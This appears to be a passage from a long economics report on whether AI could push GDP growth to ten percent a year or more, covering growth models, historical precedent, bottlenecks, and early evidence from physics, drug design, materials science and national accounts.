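| Use of AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in cost per task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

Without AI, GDP in the model grows by 2 percent a year. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a point to growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year, workers receive 45 percent of all income instead of 60, and almost a fifth of cognitive workers have no job. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, and putting the median answers into the model gave a result close to the substantial scenario.

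The 15 percent comes mainly from how fast AI takes over cognitive work. The model assumes that in mid-2026 AI can affect 14 percent of tasks and people use it for 10 percent of those, or 1.4 percent of all work. In the extreme scenario, this share rises about 21-fold in three and a half years. With the 2030 assumptions, the formula gives a TFP gain of roughly 14 percent. Output rises more than TFP because companies also buy a lot of new capital, mostly computers, to do work that people did before. Nearly all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so most of the gain comes very quickly.

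New ideas contribute almost nothing. The share of GDP spent on research follows the same path in every scenario, so 32 percent more GDP means 32 percent more research. By 2030 the extra research has raised the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent. Even if it continued for decades, the stock would end up only about 10 percent higher than without AI.

The model can't be used to test whether AI research would lead to explosive growth, because Korinek and colleagues left out the loop in which new ideas make AI better. They set AI's progress in advance and say their result for innovation is probably a lower bound. Growth of 15 percent also couldn't last long in the model, because AI already does nearly half of all cognitive work in 2030 and that share can only about double. Sustaining 15 percent growth would require robots that do physical work, which the model excludes, or much faster research.

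### Does the Industrial Revolution make a tenfold acceleration plausible?

A prediction in 1700 that growth would become ten times faster would have been right, though it would have sounded absurd, as the same prediction does today. Halperin reports in *Macrohistory in Six Facts* that growth in GDP per person rose from 0.01 percent a year to 0.1 percent around 1750, 1 percent around 1870 and 2 percent in modern times. Davidson's report shows the same pattern in total world output, whose growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent.

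David Roodman, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, extended this trend by fitting a curve to about 12,000 years of output estimates. The curve predicts infinite output by 2047, which nobody takes literally. Davidson gives some weight both to this curve and to the steady growth of the past 150 years. For the near future, he gives more weight to the steady growth because the data are newer and better. Halperin likewise treats forecasting as a choice between the long-run trend and the recent steady growth.

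The most detailed reply is Clancy's *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (2026). British GDP per person grew by an average of 0.07 percent a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02 percent a year from 1850 to 1913, which is about 15 times faster. Clancy accepts these figures but thinks the comparison with a tenfold acceleration today is misleading.

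Before the Industrial Revolution, output varied widely from year to year and average growth was close to zero, so single years with growth ten times the average were fairly common. Someone in 1700 who heard that growth would average 1 percent would have recognised the rate from many individual years, even though it had never lasted. Today, years with growth ten times the long-run world average are much rarer, and growth of 20 or 30 percent would be outside the experience of frontier economies.

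Clancy therefore measures the acceleration against the usual variation in growth, using its standard deviation, a measure of how far yearly figures typically lie from their average. The calculation has the form

new growth = today's growth + (past rise / past variation) × today's variation.

Suppose, for illustration, that British growth used to vary by 5 percentage points and growth at the frontier now varies by 4. The rise in British growth from 0.07 to 1.02 percent was 0.95 points, about a fifth of the old variation. An equivalent rise today would be a fifth of 4 points, or about 0.8 points. Using the actual data, Clancy finds that an acceleration like the Industrial Revolution would raise growth in frontier economies to about 2.8 percent a year.

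Clancy's yardstick may make the old acceleration look too small. Much of the variation in a farming economy came from good and bad harvests, which have little to do with how fast technology can improve. Errors in the medieval figures may also make growth look more variable than it was. For these reasons, 2.8 percent is not an upper limit.

But the ratio of 15 is a worse guide, because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. If early growth had averaged 0.03 percent instead of 0.07, the same later growth would be a 34-fold acceleration. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson estimate that English TFP did not grow at all between 1250 and 1590, which would make the ratio for TFP infinite. Measuring the rise in percentage points avoids this problem. Growth rose by 0.95 points, and adding that to today's 2 percent gives about 3 percent, close to Clancy's result.

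The case that long-run history was already heading towards explosive growth also has weaknesses. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* reports that the kind of model behind these forecasts may no longer predict ever-faster growth when researchers estimate a key part of it from more recent data. It also argues that the model probably overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times.

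Economists also disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution and how suddenly it came. In Clancy's figures for GDP per person, the acceleration takes about two centuries. Clark, in *The Industrial Revolution*, finds that growth in English productivity rose from close to zero to nearly 1 percent a year within about 50 years of 1800, and that simple economic models can't explain why.

*Explosive growth from substitution* suggests that a better way to use the Industrial Revolution as a precedent is to identify what made growth accelerate then and ask how far the same thing is happening now. If the cause was larger populations and their ideas, as Davidson's account implies, AI would have to replace people in nearly all kinds of work to have the same effect. No earlier machine did that, so we can't infer from the Industrial Revolution how fast growth would be if AI did.

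## What could keep growth slow even if AI does the research?

AI may produce new designs much faster than people can use them. Companies still have to build factories, install machines and find customers. Some of these obstacles would limit how large the economy can get, while others would only delay its growth.

### Why unlimited progress on half the tasks only doubles output

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation. They divide production into many tasks, which people do until somebody automates them. In the simplest version, from the economist Joseph Zeira, the exponent α in the growth-accounting formula is the share of tasks that machines do, and output per worker grows in the long run at the growth rate of A divided by (1 − α). If A grows by 1.33 percent a year, raising α from one third to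 two thirds would double growth from 2 to 4 percent. But growth has not kept rising in this way over those two centuries.

Aghion and colleagues suggest that growth could stay slow because of the "cost disease" described by the economist William Baumol. Farming and manufacturing improved quickly and became a smaller part of GDP, while many services improved slowly and became a larger part. Growth then depends more and more on work that is essential but hard to improve.

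The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In Zeira's version, the elasticity is one. If the elasticity is one half and a task becomes half as expensive as the others, people use only about 41 percent more of it, so they spend less on it in total.

With an elasticity of one half and two groups of tasks, output is

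Y = 1 / (a₁/X₁ + a₂/X₂),

where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of work done in each group and a₁ and a₂ are constants. Suppose the first group accounts for a share s of all costs and becomes m times more productive. Output is then multiplied by

1 / (s/m + 1 − s).

| Share of costs that improves | 10 times more productive | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
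| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Unlimited progress on half of all tasks, measured by cost, would only double output. A tenfold gain would need unlimited progress on 90 percent of tasks, or finite progress on a larger share.

These figures assume that workers and machines stay on their current tasks. If those freed by unlimited progress on half the tasks all moved to the other half, output would rise fourfold. With such moves, a tenfold gain would require unlimited progress on about 68 percent of tasks. Moving takes time, because an accountant can't become an electrician overnight and new electricians need tools. The 90 percent figure therefore describes the early years better than the long run.

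### How strong are the weak links?

Economists call essential tasks that are slow to improve "weak links". Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. There are now more radiologists, and they are paid more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume an elasticity of 0.3, which makes weak links even more important than in the example above. They cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity between capital and labour, and argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower. As further evidence, they note that the share of business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors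 as in the 1970s.

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited productivity in software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if it is 0.3. They treat cognitive work as a third of GDP and find that unlimited productivity in that work would raise GDP by 18 percent. With an elasticity of 0.3, a tenfold gain would require unlimited progress on 99.5 percent of tasks, or on 80 percent if the freed workers and machines could move to any other task.

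Weak links also help explain past growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks. If American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, they would have lost at least 87 percent of their TFP growth up to 2023.

The weakest part of this work is its measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far businesses had automated each one in different years. If the true pace was half ChatGPT's estimate, the estimated gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

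### How quickly could growth speed up?

Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future with a model in which automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have in American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with steady growth.

In a simulation where machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so its early dates are too optimistic.

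The slower simulation is less reassuring for sceptics than it looks. Its long-run growth rate is

Φ × n / (1 − Φ),

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly each round of growth leads to the next. Jones and Tonetti use a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1 percent, which gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year, although the economy takes far more than a century to get there. With a Φ of 0.90 the result would be 9 percent, and above 1 growth would become explosive. Nobody can measure Φ precisely enough to choose between these outcomes.

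If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. But in the slower simulation, this limit makes no visible difference for about 75 years, so for the next few decades the speed of automation matters more than whether it will ever be complete.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones, predicts at least 30 percent growth by 2040. It also forecasts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030. After that, the remaining weak links would mostly be things like energy, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks would hardly matter.

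The reasoning is sound if the robots arrive. A company that builds robots, power stations and mines can keep expanding even if people still run kindergartens. But the evidence for 2030 is thin because it relies heavily on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. Those tasks mostly involve work on a computer, and progress on them may not carry over to physical work such as rewiring an old house.

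Growth can also be very fast before automation is complete. In Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*, simulated growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and can exceed 30 percent a year when it has automated 50 to 70 percent of them. Its default elasticity is about 0.6, twice the figure Jones and Tonetti use. Even if output has a limit, it can grow fast before reaching it. A one-time doubling of output from automation would add about 7 percentage points a year to growth if it took ten years, but only 2.3 if it took thirty.

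### When computing power sets the pace

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies what happens once AI can do every kind of work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from accessory work, which doesn't have to. Energy production, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks, while fine dining and the performing arts may be accessory.

As computing power grows, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. Output then becomes

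Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is total computing power and H is human work, measured by roughly how much computing it would take to replace it. Because Q keeps growing and H doesn't, output ends up growing at the same rate as computing power. If AI also does the science, growth is

growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β).

With β at 3.1, if computing power grew 20 percent a year, the economy would grow about 26 percent a year. Restrepo's result therefore rules out infinite growth but not explosive growth. Restrepo also takes the growth of computing power as given. If a richer economy built computers at an ever faster rate, growth could accelerate, as it does in Erdil and Besiroglu's model.

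A shortage of computing power could delay faster growth. Restrepo cites estimates that imply 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain, so matching eight billion brains would take 8 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁷. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations a second. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI computing power have recently, it would match eight billion brains in 7 to 15 years. If it grew 22 percent a year, it would take 33 to 68 years.

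Bara argues that physical work could remain a bottleneck much longer than cognitive work because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or folding clothes, are often hard for machines. In Bara's example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. If computing power grows 22 percent a year, AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92.

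Those dates are only illustrations. The estimates Bara cites imply a gap of from a hundredfold to ten millionfold, and the example uses the largest gap. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, even that gap would put the two dates at 2.5 and 20 years. Robots also need motors, hands and batteries, which a count of computing operations leaves out.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep growing very quickly, but they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. In their view, double-digit growth requires five things:

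- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
- The extra output finds buyers, and companies invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI makes technology improve explosively by automating research.

The condition about fast automation is the hardest to meet. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the share of all work done with AI has to rise 21-fold in three and a half years for growth to reach 15 percent. Companies could adopt AI faster than they adopted electric motors, since much of it needs only a computer they already own. But physical work needs new equipment, and a company may have to redesign its whole business around AI.

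Moll and Imas say that all five conditions must hold, which is too strong for the one about research. In the same extreme scenario, new ideas contribute almost nothing. Machines that build machines could also produce double-digit growth with today's technology if machines did all the work and people reinvested about half of output. Explosive progress in research would make such growth easier to reach and sustain.

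### Would people buy more of what machines make?

As machine-made products get cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their money on them, as happened with farm products. A reviewer of Davidson's report, quoted in *On Not Feeling the AGI*, points out that overall growth moves towards the growth rate of the slowest-improving products people buy.

Suppose that half of spending goes on products whose productivity rises by 30 percent a year and half on products where it rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of one half, and workers free to move, the economy develops as follows:

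| Years from now | Share of spending on the fast-improving half | Growth over the next year | Output (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 14% | 1 |
| 10 | 22% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 7% | 2.8% | 4.2 |
| 30 | 2% | 1.5% | 5.2 |

Growth starts in double digits and returns to normal within about 25 years, even though the fast-improving half never slows down. Output after 30 years is still five times its starting level, compared with 1.8 times at steady growth of 2 percent.

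Growth therefore depends on what people want as well as on what technology can do. If people mostly want childcare from a person they trust, live music or a house in a particular neighbourhood, cheaper machine-made products will add little to growth. Moll and Imas list these "relational goods", messy jobs and scarce physical inputs among the things that could keep growth slow.

Restrepo doubts that the preference for people is fixed. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is always available, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. Some would, but work that people prefer humans to do limits growth only if it takes up a rising share of spending. If people are content with about as much live music as they have now, the rest of the economy can keep growing without more musicians.

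People may also choose to work less as they get richer. Jones expects this and considers it a good thing. But while human work is still a bottleneck, shorter hours lower output. If everyone worked half as much, the tasks that only people can do would get half as much labour.

As Jones notes, whatever is scarce earns a high return, which gives investors a reason to produce more of it. Investment can increase the supply of transformers, chip factories and trained electricians, though each takes years to expand. It can't create more land near the centre of London. Taller buildings and better transport can give more people access to such places, but if people keep competing for them, they will spend much of their extra income on higher rents.

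### Who would buy the output and pay for the machines?

Weak demand could keep growth slow if people lose their jobs to AI and income goes mainly to the owners of machines, who save more of it than workers do. Total income would still be enough to buy total output, because someone receives the income from every sale. But if companies don't want to borrow and invest the owners' savings, sales fall and some machines stand idle.

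Central banks can respond to weak demand by cutting interest rates, and governments can respond by moving income to people who will spend it. Restrepo mentions a universal dividend paid from the income generated by computers. If companies invest the extra savings in new machines, growth speeds up because the economy reinvests a larger share of its output. Weak demand is therefore more likely to slow growth for a decade than to limit it permanently.

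Investors could still lose confidence before the benefits arrive. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026), technology companies' trillion-dollar investment in AI may pay off only if productivity nearly triples. If it doesn't, the companies may stop building for several years. The existing chips would remain useful for a while, but they age much faster than the railways and fibre-optic cables from earlier investment booms.

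### Could cyberattacks cancel the gains?

Athey, Gandal and Moore argue in *Systemic Cyber Risk* (2026) that many companies now depend on the same few software products, so a single flaw can affect all of them at once. Individual companies are better defended than before, but the growth in this shared risk has outweighed that improvement.

AI makes software flaws easier to find. *Azeem Azhar on the Explosion of Hacking and Other AI Issues* (Krugman, 2026) discusses a recent attack involving PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Azhar, a technology writer, says AI systems can now search for weaknesses continuously and combine several in one attack. Jones warns that weak links make such attacks more damaging, because breaking one essential part of the economy can stop the rest.

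Attacks would have to be enormous to prevent double-digit growth by themselves. If one destroyed 5 percent of a year's output, an economy growing by 10 percent a year would make up the loss in about six months. If attacks destroyed 5 percent every year, output would be 5 percent lower but would grow just as fast. They would keep reducing growth only if they destroyed a larger share of output each year. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. The greater risk is probably that banks, hospitals and power companies become afraid to connect AI to important systems, which would slow automation.

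### How much would experiments slow research?

AI can think of experiments much faster than anyone can carry them out. Jones points out that computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Even if AI made those decisions, cells would still take days to grow, and a trial measuring five-year survival would take at least five years.

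Suppose a new drug takes four years to find and seven to test in people. If AI made finding it a hundred times faster but testing still took seven years, the total would fall from 11 years to just over seven, making the whole process only about 1.6 times as fast.

But a fixed delay doesn't necessarily reduce the number of discoveries. If companies ran ten times as many trials at once, ten times as many drugs would reach patients each year after the initial wait, though this would require many more volunteers, doctors and hospital beds. Choosing better drugs to test would also help. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so if AI raised the success rate from 10 to 40 percent, the same number of trials would produce four times as many drugs.

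Delays do limit growth when each advance depends on results from the last. If every round of experiments takes T years and multiplies technology by G, the growth rate is

G^(1/T) − 1.

If each round takes five years, growth of 10 percent a year requires technology to improve by 61 percent per round, and growth of 30 percent a year requires a 3.7-fold improvement. Software developers can finish a round in days, so this limit hardly affects them, but it could hold back medicine, materials and energy for decades.

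Large instruments take even longer. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved its Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and first circulated a beam in 2008. AI could improve the design and robots could speed up construction, but concrete would still need time to set, and engineers would still have to test thousands of magnets.

Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape in minutes or hours, while working it out in a laboratory can take months or years. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over five decades. In fields without such a record, AI may first need many new experiments.

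Part of the delay is also a choice, because companies can develop medicines much faster when governments cover the financial risk. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they had an authorised vaccine less than eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. They ran stages of testing in parallel and began manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. This was expensive, and researchers already had years of work on related viruses to build on.

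Aghion and colleagues conclude that weak links in research can prevent explosive growth even if AI automates most of the work. They also warn that if some steps still need human researchers, AI could help rivals take over the market for a new product so quickly that companies stop paying for those researchers. In the extreme case, growth could slow or even end.

### What would GDP miss?

Moll and Imas add that GDP may not fully capture what people gain from AI, because it counts a product at the price people pay, which can be far less than the product is worth to them. Jones uses a standard figure of 10 million dollars for the value of preventing one death, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to the average person. If AI helped to invent a pill that removed this risk and sold for 1,000 dollars, each sale would add at most 1,000 dollars to GDP, while the gain in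 welfare would be about a hundred times as large.

Free services raise a similar problem. Suppose someone who would once have paid a lawyer 500 dollars for a will now gets an equally good one free from an AI system. If statisticians treated the two wills as the same product, they would record a fall in price and no loss of real output. If they counted only the lawyer's lost sale, real GDP would fall even though the person was better off. Extra free time would not appear in GDP.

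GDP can also overstate the benefits of AI. When companies buy more software and hire more staff to protect against AI-driven attacks, some of that spending raises GDP even if the companies are no safer than before. Welfare could therefore rise much faster or somewhat more slowly than output, but neither possibility makes GDP itself more likely to grow by 10 percent a year.

### Permanent limits and delays

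Regulation could delay automation in every part of the economy. Governments license doctors and drivers, approve medicines and decide where companies can build. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people intend. They concluded that none decisively rules out such growth.

Competition between countries could weaken these rules, as Shulman expects for building permits. Few governments would ignore a large change in relative economic and military power. If one country allowed automation and grew by 10 percent a year while another grew by 2 percent, the first country's economy would double relative to the second's in about nine years and grow almost tenfold relative to it in thirty.

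The pressure would be strongest on factories, data centres and weapons. It would be weaker on schools, courts and care homes, because a country that keeps people in these jobs doesn't lose the work to foreign rivals. Voters could decide to keep people in these jobs permanently, and such services are a large part of rich countries' economies. If they made up 20 percent of costs, the formula with an elasticity of one half would limit the gain from automating everything else to fivefold, or 25-fold if all the freed workers and machines could move into these services.

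The table separates obstacles that would lower output permanently from those that would only delay it.

| Obstacle | Effect on output | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Essential tasks that machines can never do | Permanently lower | Nothing, by definition |
| Physical tasks that machines can't do yet | Delayed | Better and cheaper robots |
| Preference for people over machines | Permanently lower if its share of spending keeps rising | A change in tastes |
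| Land and other fixed inputs | Permanently lower if nothing can replace them | Substitutes |
| Shortages of chips, power or skilled workers | Delayed | Investment and training |
| Weak demand or a collapse in investment | Delayed | Lower interest rates, redistribution |
| Slow experiments | Delayed, with slower growth where each advance needs the last | Simulation, parallel trials |
| Cyberattacks | Lower while the damage continues | Better defences |
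| Regulation | Delayed, or permanently lower where voters keep it | Competition, political change |

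## What has AI changed so far, and what do forecasters expect?

By late 2026 AI could do many calculations that take an expert in theoretical physics a day, and it was helping laboratories find useful molecules. Its effect on American productivity was still small. A calculation adds to output only when it leads to something people can make and sell, so forecasts of growth depend on how quickly that happens.

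### Calculations in theoretical physics

Around May 2026 Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, gave a leading AI model a problem that he had solved but never published. The model got the answer wrong but did better than Raju expected, according to Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). Raju and his colleagues then collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert without AI about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field much longer.

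Many contributors took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed it so that nobody could look up the answer. One problem is to redo a published calculation about black holes in four dimensions instead of five. To solve it, a physicist has to find the paper, rework the equations and write a program that can handle the points where those equations break down.

In early results that Raju presented in September, leading models solved about 60 percent of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90 percent of the full set. When Raju's team gave Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it identified mistakes in those solutions instead. The contributors corrected them, which brought Astra's score to 49 out of 50. Without web search, it solved 46. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cost of less than three dollars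 a problem.

Each system attempted the set only once, so a difference of a few problems between systems means little. The problems are also what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" research, which uses known methods to extend a known result. Contributors kept important open problems for their own papers.

AI agents have solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, but at the time of the test they had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. Chandra and colleagues think this is because calculation comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory, chosen a question and made it calculable. In their experience, agents are bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first one proves too hard, and the new problems they suggest are often dull. Chandra and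 colleagues acknowledge that these are impressions, and other physicists may have had better luck.

### Whole research projects

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test that covers more of the research process. 42 physicists turned their own past projects, which had taken about 270 days each on average, into 56 tasks. An AI agent receives a short brief, like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, and has ten hours to produce numerical results and a paper. It passes only if the numbers are right and the paper meets every requirement that the physicist considers essential.

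Astra, which had solved 98 percent of Raju's problems, passed only 23 percent of the time. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, passed 27 percent of the time. It got the right numbers in 46 percent of attempts, but many of those attempts failed on the quality of the research or the paper.

The physicists also read 168 attempts by Astra to find out why it failed. Of the 143 attempts first marked as failures, 48 percent involved reasoning that wasn't rigorous enough and 34 percent involved poor physical intuition. (An attempt could have both faults.) Typically, the agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not reveal the mistake. Wrong calculations and gaps in knowledge were less of a problem. The graders had wrongly failed nine attempts, so the true pass rate is slightly higher.

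Passing even a quarter of such tasks in ten hours is a large change, because they used to take months. Opus 5.5 passed 45 percent of the tasks at least once in three attempts, so running a project several times can help. But an expert still has to recognise the good attempt.

Some physicists already save a lot of time with AI. One reported that Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours, work that had originally taken him a year and 500 pages of calculations by hand. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty solutions in Raju's set, now has Astra check one of his old papers a day, and it finds something to comment on in almost every one. OpenAI gives Karch a free subscription. These cases show what AI can do for a willing expert, but nobody has measured how much faster physics as a whole is progressing.

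Much of physics also depends on equipment. Smidt (2026) points out in *Physics Is Different* that researchers in some fields get only a few hours at a time on a synchrotron, a large machine that produces intense X-rays. Researchers have used AI to search for better gravitational-wave detector designs. In simulations, dozens of these designs were more sensitive than the planned next generation of detectors, but cost and engineering are major obstacles to building them. AI has had more practical effect in existing detectors, where it helps keep the mirrors steady and picks out likely signals within seconds.

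### Proteins and medicines

Laboratory tests are a better guide to economic value than calculations because they show whether a molecule works. Protein design has some of the highest success rates. BindCraft, a program that Martin Pacesa and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, designs proteins that attach to a chosen target, which is how many drugs work. Across 12 targets, the share of tested designs that attached averaged 46 percent and ranged from 10 to 100 percent.

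Antibodies are harder to design. Chai Discovery, a company with a commercial interest in the result, reported in 2025 that 16 percent of the antibodies designed by its Chai-2 model attached to their targets, compared with less than 0.1 percent for earlier computer methods. At the 16 percent rate, a laboratory that tests 20 designs can expect about three to attach, whereas it once had to screen thousands or millions of candidates.

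In chemistry, a team led by James Collins at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used AI to generate millions of possible antibiotics. They made 24, and seven worked against bacteria in the laboratory. Two also reduced drug-resistant infections in mice.

A drug called rentosertib, meant to treat a disease that scars the lungs, has got further. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target protein and to design the drug. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial was small and mainly tested safety, so larger trials are needed to show whether the benefit is real.

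None of these molecules was on sale when the results appeared. New molecules can be worth a great deal, but these are new uses of known chemistry. They are a different kind of advance from the discoveries that made whole industries possible, such as the new physical effect that Bardeen and Brattain found in germanium in 1947.

### Two warnings from materials science

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, including about 380,000 that looked stable enough to make. At the same time, the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Together these results suggested that machines could now predict new materials and produce them.

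Other chemists soon disputed how many of the materials were new. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed GNoME's predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. A group including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop examined the A-Lab's products and concluded that none was new.

Much of the trouble came from disorder. Prediction programs usually give each element its own fixed position in a crystal's repeating pattern, but in real crystals two elements often share the same positions at random. A program can therefore predict a "new" ordered compound when the laboratory will produce a disordered one that chemists have known for years. Palgrave and Schoop's group thought this explained two thirds of the A-Lab's successes.

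The same problem has come up since with Microsoft's MatterGen, a model published in 2025 that generates crystal structures with requested properties. Researchers made one designed to have a stiffness of 200 gigapascals and measured 169 gigapascals, which is fairly close. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the material was a disordered compound first described in 1972.

The other warning concerns a study of a company's research laboratory. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the study's data or findings. The study, by an MIT doctoral student, had reported in late 2024 that an AI tool helped more than a thousand scientists discover 44 percent more materials and file 39 percent more patents, and that product innovation rose by 17 percent. Economists wanted this kind of evidence because it followed AI's effects from the laboratory to new products. People still cite the 44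 percent figure in arguments about AI and growth, but it should not be used as evidence.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

There is better evidence of a speed-up in AI research itself. In November, METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

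Outsiders can't fully check this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also has mixed interests, since a fast pace impresses investors but worries regulators.

AI research is an unusually easy field to speed up. Many of its experiments are computer programs that finish in hours and produce a score. The researchers are mostly programmers, and programming is among the things AI does best. A chemist has to make a compound before testing it, and a particle physicist may wait years for an instrument. In physics, too, AI already does well on well-specified tasks such as Raju's problems, but less well on whole projects.

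If AI doubled the pace of research in every field, TFP growth in the semi-endogenous model would at first rise from about 1 percent a year to 2. It would then gradually fall as ideas got harder to find, unless AI kept improving or companies used more of it. A doubling would be a very large gain for science, but growth of 10 percent a year would need a far larger speedup.

### The investment boom and GDP

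So far AI has affected the American economy mostly through spending on data centres. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that the boom could require investment of 3.6 percent of GDP a year until 2032. That is more than half of what the country now invests in research, software and other intellectual products.

The effect on GDP is much smaller because much of the equipment is imported. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends 100 million dollars on a data centre, including 70 million on imported servers, investment rises by 100 million but GDP rises by only 30 million.

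In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), an economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Including the extra spending by people whose shares had gone up, the total was 0.6 percent, which an economy growing at 2 percent a year adds in less than four months. Furman warns that this is only one model, and it leaves out any gains from using AI. A collapse in share prices and investment would take away about as much as the boom added.

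American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow in a year at the same pace, so GDP grew only about 1.1 percent over the three months.

One quarter's growth is weak evidence of the trend. The chart accompanying Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth rising from 0.1 percent in early 2025 to 4 percent in the next quarter, then falling to 0.2 percent by the end of the year. Growth has averaged 3.1 percent since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), which was written when the official third-quarter estimate was still 3.4 percent.

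### Has AI raised productivity?

Productivity is a better test than GDP, because a building boom can raise GDP for a while without making anyone more efficient. Output per hour in American business, excluding farms, was 2.4 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The agency's first estimate was 2.1 percent. The table puts this in context.

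| Period | Growth in output per hour (percent a year) |
|---|---|
| 1947–2026 | 2.2 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 |
| 2019–2026 | 2.3 |

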